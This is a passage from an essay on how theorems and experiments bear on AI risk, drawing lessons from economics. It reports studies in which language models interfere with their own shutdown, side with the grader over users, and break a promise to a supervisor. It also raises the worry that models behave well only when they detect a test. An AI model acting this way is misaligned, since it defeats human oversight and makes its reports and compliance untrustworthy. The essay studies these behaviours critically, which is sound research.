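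Palisade later tested more models and wordings. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues reported that some models still interfered with shutdown after explicit instructions not to, in one case in 97 per cent of runs. The rates varied widely with the wording. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing orders.

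Rajamanoharan thinks the models were trying to finish a task, not to preserve themselves. This makes little difference to Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot also resists shutdown only so that it can keep playing chess. The effect of the added sentence matters more, because a system with a fixed goal that shutdown would frustrate has no reason to stop resisting when someone clarifies the instructions. So at least in the DeepMind tests, the models don't seem to have had such a goal.

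These experiments support a modest form of Omohundro's informal claim, that a system working on a task will sometimes remove obstacles to it, including an off switch. They give almost no support to the theorem, because nobody varied the models' goals. But a conclusion can still be true when a theorem is only weak evidence for it, and a model that interferes with its own shutdown is a problem whether or not most reward functions favour that behaviour.

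### Does training teach models to please the grader?

Turner doubts that trained systems want reward, but this is hard to check by watching a model. If the grader (the program that scores the model's work) rewards what the developers intend, a model trying to do what they intend will act the same as one trying to get a high score.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader prefers code written in style A and that users prefer style B. The second copy's documents said the reverse. If the first copy uses style A more often than the second does, the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

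The documents had to describe both the grader's preference and the users' differing preference. An earlier version described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target each time on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attributed this to how well that version had learned its role, which fits with the unmodified model already favouring the grader. Even so, we can't infer much from a reading close to zero about whom a model is trying to please.

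They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law. This suggests that later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The rise was clear on two of the four sets of tasks used in the earlier check, but results on the other two were mixed.

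In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but then couldn't finish its task without it. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

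In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar pattern. The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it had seen any documents, so the bad belief does not explain that figure. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which led a model that usually broke its promise to keep it. This is worrying, because the honesty might last only as long as the model holds that belief.

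These findings call for caution, partly because the checkpoints had none of the safety training that companies normally give models before release. Models also often suspect they are being tested. OpenAI has reported that, by the end of this kind of training, some models reasoned so elaborately about being evaluated that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for us to know why, but the original result may not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

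None of the power-seeking theorems predicts what Højmark and colleagues found. Their result makes it more plausible that some trained systems pursue something like reward, which the theorems require. But it also makes counting goals seem less relevant, because pleasing a grader is one particular goal, and if training tends to produce it, we shouldn't treat every permutation of goals as equally likely. It would be more useful to ask what such a system does when it believes nobody is grading.

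### An equation for how habits spread in training

The power-seeking theorems leave out training, and some researchers have started to build formal theories of it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, sets out a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that people can test claims they now argue about in words. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it on several kinds of training run.

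Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked separately on the same question and arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The last term accounts for any change in the s of a given answer during the step. It is zero for traits we can judge from the answer alone, such as flattery.

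Suppose 40 of every 100 answers flatter the user, and 30 of those are correct. Of the other 60, 30 are also correct. The reward depends only on correctness, and one training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.7. Flattering answers then rise from 40 in every 100 to 30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.7 = 43. This increase, 0.03 as a share of all answers, equals the covariance between flattery and the multiplier. Flattery wasn't rewarded, but it spread because flattering answers were more often correct, an effect Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

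They tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The suggestion was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run, and a control run had no suggestions. The reward again depended only on correctness. At intervals they measured how far a wrong suggestion pulled the model's answers towards it, and the change closely matched the total they had calculated from the equation.

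This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms and so holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it. Soubki and colleagues calculated ω by comparing the model before and after each step, so they could calculate it only once the step had happened. They tested whether a sample of answers is large enough to estimate the terms accurately. That is useful for monitoring a training run, but a forecast needs a separate theory of what ω will be.

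The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to one. It concerns a common method of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. A behaviour's advantage is how far its answers score above their group's average, measured in standard deviations. In each batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage. For a behaviour found in 1 per cent of answers with an advantage of 2, that product is 0.02. For one found in half of them with an advantage of 0.1, it is 0.05, so the more common behaviour grows faster at first. The report compares predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs, and finds that frequency and advantage together predict changes in behaviour more accurately.

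If this is roughly right, it is another reason to distrust a simple count of goals. A count gives the same weight to a goal that a model acts on in half its answers as to one it never acts on. But in the equation, a behaviour that never occurs gets no reinforcement, however well it would have scored.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) gives a formula that predicts, from the model before reinforcement learning begins, whether its answers will at first get longer or shorter. The formula was right in all three settings tested. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is encouraging but slight evidence. Answer length is also much easier to measure than a motive.

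### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

One prediction of Apollo Research's framework bears directly on AI risk. With the same total computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 10,000 practice attempts. A trick that works for only one kind of task gets 1,000 attempts to improve if they divide the total evenly among 10 kinds, but only 10 if they divide it among 1,000 kinds. A strategy that works for every kind can improve on all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

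An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, works this idea out in a toy model. In each task the model reasons about its reward with probability p, and otherwise relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected score is

p × (average score when it reasons about reward) + (1 − p) × (average score when it doesn't).

Training raises p when the first average is higher, and practice improves both kinds of skill. Some of what the model learns on one task transfers to others. The rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the greater the variety of tasks the toy model needs before that reasoning takes over.

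This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Given these assumptions, it isn't surprising that training favours reward-seeking when there are more tasks to transfer between. A critic like Pfleiderer would ask for evidence of both assumptions before applying the conclusion to a real system. One reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training may therefore favour general skills of every kind, including the ones developers want.

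*Physics of RL* acknowledges these weaknesses and describes its assumptions as strong and unrealistic. One example it gives is the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is reasoning about reward. It also proposes experiments on small language models in which researchers could set the advantage of reward-seeking themselves and measure how well it transfers. This makes its argument easier to test than the power-seeking theorems, which depend on a distribution of goals that nobody knows how to measure.

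The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because the later checkpoints had more training but not necessarily more varied training. A proper test would give copies of one model the same amount of training on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, then use something like Højmark and colleagues' method to see which copies side with the grader. If the copies trained on more kinds of task were no more likely to side with it, we would have to reject at least one of the assumptions.

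## Which safeguards carry over from economics to AI risk?

Romer based his explanation of how bad theory spreads on Akerlof's used-car market. In his 2015 article, he argued that after a few articles full of mathiness, readers trust symbols slightly less but still find it worthwhile to check whether an argument holds. After too many disappointments, they stop taking any mathematical article seriously. Authors then have no reason to do the hard work that real theory requires, and only mathiness is left.

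Suppose that working through an article takes a reader four hours, a sound article is worth ten hours to them, and mathiness is worth nothing. Reading is then worthwhile only if more than 40 per cent of articles are sound. Below that share, readers give up on careful authors as well as careless ones. In a blog post, *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, Romer wrote that it would be a serious setback for economics if such a backlash ended its commitment to careful mathematics.

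Unlike Akerlof's buyers, readers can find out whether an article is sound by spending the four hours needed to check it, and one reader can then tell everyone else. In Autor's version of the model, trusted appraisals bring sellers of good paintings back into the market. Independent criticism and machine-checked proof can do the same for writers of good theory.

### Equations impress people who can't check them

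Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested how readers respond to meaningless mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market and paid each 50 cents. They rated the quality of two real research abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food-sharing and one about the job prospects of former prisoners. For each person, he randomly chose one of the abstracts and added a final sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

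| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect is small, less than a quarter of the standard deviation, and a five-minute online task is very different from peer review. Eriksson counted medicine among the fields where the effect didn't appear, but only 16 people were from that field, and their result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 11. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson also cited a 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying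 to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

Romer expected disappointed readers to distrust equations, whereas many readers in Eriksson's experiment gave them extra credit. Both reactions are possible because readers may grow cynical if they can check the equations, but otherwise never learn that they should. Much of the audience for arguments about AI risk, including officials and journalists, can't check them. Eriksson's experiment used nonsense math, which the power-seeking theorems are not, so it shows only that such readers may give a theorem credit for the wrong reasons.

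Specialists have their own version of the problem. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) applied Romer's term "mathiness" to machine learning. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of technical depth. Lipton and Steinhardt's best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. The paper includes a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the theorem had little to do with Adam's main use, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. The paper's experiments still showed that Adam worked well.

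In 2018, a page of mathematics was at least a sign that somebody had spent time on it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a computer-checkable proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres took about 20 years of human work. This year Anthropic's AI produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. When a system can write proofs this quickly, a long proof is little evidence of how much thought went into an argument. Checking also takes less work now, but only for the part of an argument that a computer can check.

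### What a machine-checked proof certifies

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified four things:

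1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

The first of these needed human judgement, and mathematicians had supplied it well before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Computers did most of the rest. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom without proving it.

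A proof checker can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spate of them that year, when AI models became very good at finding flaws in Lean and similar programs. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove, though Breitner hadn't seen one do so unless somebody told it to. In response, Breitner wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The community ran it on the Riemann proof alongside several others.

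This settles whether the proof is valid, the first of the four questions from the start of the inquiry, about as firmly as possible. The other questions barely apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because it is a claim about numbers and there is no real system it could describe wrongly.

Even in mathematics, making a formal statement match the intended one takes care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. It still compiles, although no proof of it would. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that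 it did, but a reader who sees a paper and a checked file side by side could easily assume so.

A written proof can also differ from the Lean proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow. The theorem is still proved, because Lean checked a proof of it, but that check doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

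### Misleading names in code about AI safety

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a Lean proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, then adds definitions for "aligned" AI systems and claims that they provide mathematical guarantees of safety. The code requires much less than the names in it imply.

| Name in the code | Li's description | What the code requires |
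|---|---|---|
| safetyConstraint | The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes | For any lottery that risks catastrophe, the AI likes some lottery at least as much |
| datasetCoverage | The data cover the space of preferences well enough | There is at least one comparison |
| consistentPreferences | The data contain no cycles | No comparison appears in both directions |

Every agent likes a lottery at least as much as that same lottery, so every agent meets the safety constraint, including one that wants a catastrophe above all else. The consistency condition would allow an agent to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

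A fourth condition, deferencePrinciple, is supposed to make the AI respect clear human preferences, but it seems to be reversed. Suppose people prefer tea to poison. If they like something no more than poison, they also like it no more than tea. The condition then requires the AI to like poison at least as much as tea. This assumes that the symbols for human and AI preferences are read in the same direction, which the code doesn't specify. On that reading, a system that ranked everything in the opposite order to people would count as aligned.

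Li also describes proving that reward models fitted to suitable data have complete and transitive preferences. The printed code instead assumes this result as an axiom, and the axiom is false. The code allows a reward model with only one preference, such as lottery p over lottery q. If the data also contain only that comparison, the model satisfies every condition, but its preferences are incomplete. Lean can prove anything from a false axiom. Sutherland's list of axioms would have exposed this problem at once, but no automatic check would show that "safety constraint" is a bad name.

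The remedy is to write down, next to each formal term, what it requires and what a reader would ordinarily take it to mean. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that makes this more manageable for a large Lean project. The tool discards whatever matters only to the proof, so that people can read just the definitions that can change what the theorem means.

The same exercise is useful for arguments with no code. Lipton and Steinhardt criticised an equation in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* because it assumes that intelligence and "optimization power" can each be measured by a single number. In the equation, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by the difficulty of making improvements. If that difficulty is constant and optimization power is proportional to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. But on a scale where each doubling counts as one point,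 the same system would improve at a steady rate. Until somebody explains how to measure intelligence, we can't use the equation to predict whether there would be an intelligence explosion. Romer raised a similar question about the units of "location".

This problem is most serious for a proof that a particular system is safe. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that such a proof shows that a program meets a formal specification in a model of how programs run, but not that the specification means "no escape". Some writers now make the limits of their results easier to find. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), for example, has separate headings for what it establishes, what it doesn't, and how far its key assumptions reach.

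### Changing the assumptions

Economists have long known that analysts can get very different answers from the same data. In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983), Edward Leamer examined whether executions deter murder, using data from American states. He imagined analysts who disagreed about which other factors matter, such as poverty or the chance of being caught. Depending on the factors chosen, executions seemed either to prevent murders or to cause them. Leamer concluded that the data couldn't support a confident answer and urged economists to report how much their results change when their assumptions change.

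Checking whether a result survives a change in assumptions carries over easily, because changing an assumption in a small model takes minutes. In the robot example, a lower discount rate was enough to reverse the count of goals that favour shutdown, and the AI 2027 forecast depended far more on its fixed figure of 10 per cent than on its starting point. A model's builder is well placed to look for such weak points, as Tarsney did in proving that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions an agent might be in.

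A stronger test is whether quite different models give the same result. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Turner and colleagues, and Tarsney all represent the world differently, yet in each of their models an agent often benefits from having more resources or options. That agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the details of one model. But it isn't evidence that agents choose according to fixed goals, because all three models assume that they do.

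In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010), Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argue that better research design, especially the use of experiments and events that resemble them, improved economists' evidence more than sensitivity analysis did. Researchers can apply this lesson to AI too. They learned more about why models resisted shutdown by adding one sentence to the instructions in the shutdown tests than they could have from any number of recalculations.

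### Re-examining famous results

In the mid-1980s, Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley separately derived the result that a government should eventually stop taxing capital, even if it cares only about workers and not about capital owners. Economists taught this result and cited it in policy debates for decades. Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning then showed, in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (2020, first circulated in 2014), that the conclusion doesn't follow from the models Judd and Chamley used.

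Judd's theorem assumed that the economy, and certain quantities used in calculating the best tax, would settle down to steady values. Straub and Werning proved that this needn't happen. The result depends on how readily the owners of capital postpone spending when saving pays better. If they are reluctant to, the prospect of higher taxes later makes them save more now to protect their future income. The government can take advantage of this by promising taxes that rise over time, and the best long-run tax is well above zero. If they postpone spending readily, the best tax does fall to zero, but this can take centuries.

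A proof checker would probably not have caught the mistake, because "if everything settles down, the tax is zero" is a valid theorem. The mistake was made by readers who forgot the "if". Nearly thirty years passed before two economists checked whether the condition could be met, perhaps because academics get little career reward for re-examining a result that everyone thinks they understand.

Turner was the main author on the power-seeking theorems, and he reassessed them much sooner, about four years after the first version. That is admirable, but it isn't a safeguard to rely on, because most people who prove a theorem don't publicly express regret about it later.

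Romer advised protecting science by excluding people who ignore its norms, and he took persistent disagreement as a sign that such people were present. This would work badly for AI risk. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed enormously, but people can disagree in good faith when there are no data to settle the question. Making criticism easy is more useful. Open Philanthropy did this by asking for those reviews, and the AI 2027 forecasters did it by publishing their code.

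Outside critics need checking too. Thorstad, a philosopher, raised objections that the people who proved the theorems hadn't answered, but he also applied one of the theorems to a case that doesn't meet its conditions. Lipton and Steinhardt took several of their examples of bad practice from their own papers. Including their own work makes the criticism easier to accept, though people probably notice only some of their own mistakes.

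### Saying in advance what would count

Snider (2026) reports in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that Yudkowsky had named solving the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold before anyone solved it. Naming a threshold in advance is good practice because nobody can accuse him of inventing it afterwards. When the proof appeared, some people took it as a sign that catastrophe had become more likely.

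Snider agrees that the proof shows AI progressing quickly, but sees it as good news where someone else sees bad, and doesn't think it should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of doom. AI systems became superhuman at research before they could act independently across the real world, and Snider considers that order lucky. There has also been no "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities extend to new situations but its good behaviour doesn't.

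Naming a threshold doesn't prevent this unless people also say how likely they think AI is to cross it in a safe world and in a dangerous one. If the proof was equally likely in both, it is evidence about speed but not about safety. People also need to say what would lower their estimate of the risk. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and thinks AI has a one-in-four chance of solving a certain problem within a year. If a solution would raise their estimate to 30 per cent, then to be consistent they must lower it to about 17 per cent if the year passes without one. People announce increases after a success much more often than decreases after a year without one.

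### Where the comparison with economics breaks down

Economists get repeated chances to learn. Emons and Sheldon could inspect a whole canton's cars, and central banks have now bought bonds on a large scale many times. If an AI system permanently took power from humanity, nobody could use the data to improve the next model. So if we took no precautions until we had the kind of evidence we have about used cars, we would act too late.

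This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Economists also sometimes advise on events that have happened once or never, such as a large country leaving a currency union. AI researchers can train a model twice with a single change and compare the results, whereas economists cannot rerun the American economy of 1979 without Paul Volcker. An argument that predicts a catastrophe from a very capable system will also often imply something about less capable ones, and researchers can test that implication without waiting for the catastrophe.

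It is hard to draw conclusions about the AI systems we worry about from the ones we can test. Lucas warned economists in 1976 that people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so a pattern that held under the old policy may not hold under the new one. An AI model that can tell a test from real use might likewise behave well only in tests. Economists have an easier problem in one respect, because people's abilities stay roughly the same from one decade to the next.

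There is also less time to correct mistakes in arguments about AI risk. Economists could wait three decades for someone to correct the result about capital taxes because governments kept taxing capital anyway. The AI 2027 forecasters changed their dates substantially within a few months. Safeguards that anyone can apply before a paper appears, such as defining terms and varying assumptions, are therefore more useful for AI risk than those that depend on a discipline slowly correcting itself.

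### The case for theorems in safety work

Mathematics is still worth using because a proof can cover every case at once, including those nobody thought to test. This matters most for rare disasters. If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without failing, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but that could mean nearly a million failures in a billion uses.

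A proof covers every case in its model, but may not hold outside it. Suppose training is meant to bring a number x down to 0 by repeatedly moving x against the slope of x², which is 2x. If training were perfectly smooth, we could prove that x always approaches 0. Real training proceeds in steps. If each step subtracts 1.1 times the slope, x goes from 1 to −1.2, then to 1.44, and keeps getting further from 0. The theorem about smooth training is correct, but anyone who relied on it here would have a system that never settled down. A better theorem would include the step size, so engineers would know to keep the multiplier below 1.

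Theorems are most useful as lists of conditions that engineers can try to meet. Melo and colleagues' result about systems that always halt is one example, since developers can limit how long a program runs. A theorem is much less useful to engineers if nobody can check or bring about its conditions. Lipton and Steinhardt suggested that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. Anyone considering adding a theorem to an argument about AI risk could usefully ask the same question.

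### Who bears the burden of proof?

People who accept all these safeguards can still disagree about what to do when an argument fails to meet them. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict disaster. Others think developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as drug companies do with new medicines.

These positions are about different questions. Someone who claims that AI will probably cause a catastrophe should be able to support that claim with evidence. Whether to require a precaution depends on the evidence, the precaution's cost and the harm it might prevent. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a loss of 1,000. If it costs 1, it is worth taking when the original chance is above 0.2 per cent. If it costs 100, the original chance has to be above 20 per cent. A cheap safety test therefore needs much less evidence than a long halt to AI development.

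This reasoning can be abused, because a large enough imagined loss will justify any precaution, however far-fetched the danger. Pfleiderer's filter helps here, since we can ask whether a story about disaster fits what we already know before multiplying its probability by the loss. Precautions can also do harm, for instance by delaying a useful medicine. As Manski would point out, nobody knows the probabilities well enough to apply such thresholds exactly. But the calculation shows that a failed proof of danger isn't a proof of safety. A regulator could accept all of Thorstad's criticisms of the theorems and still ask a developer for evidence about a particular system before allowing its release.
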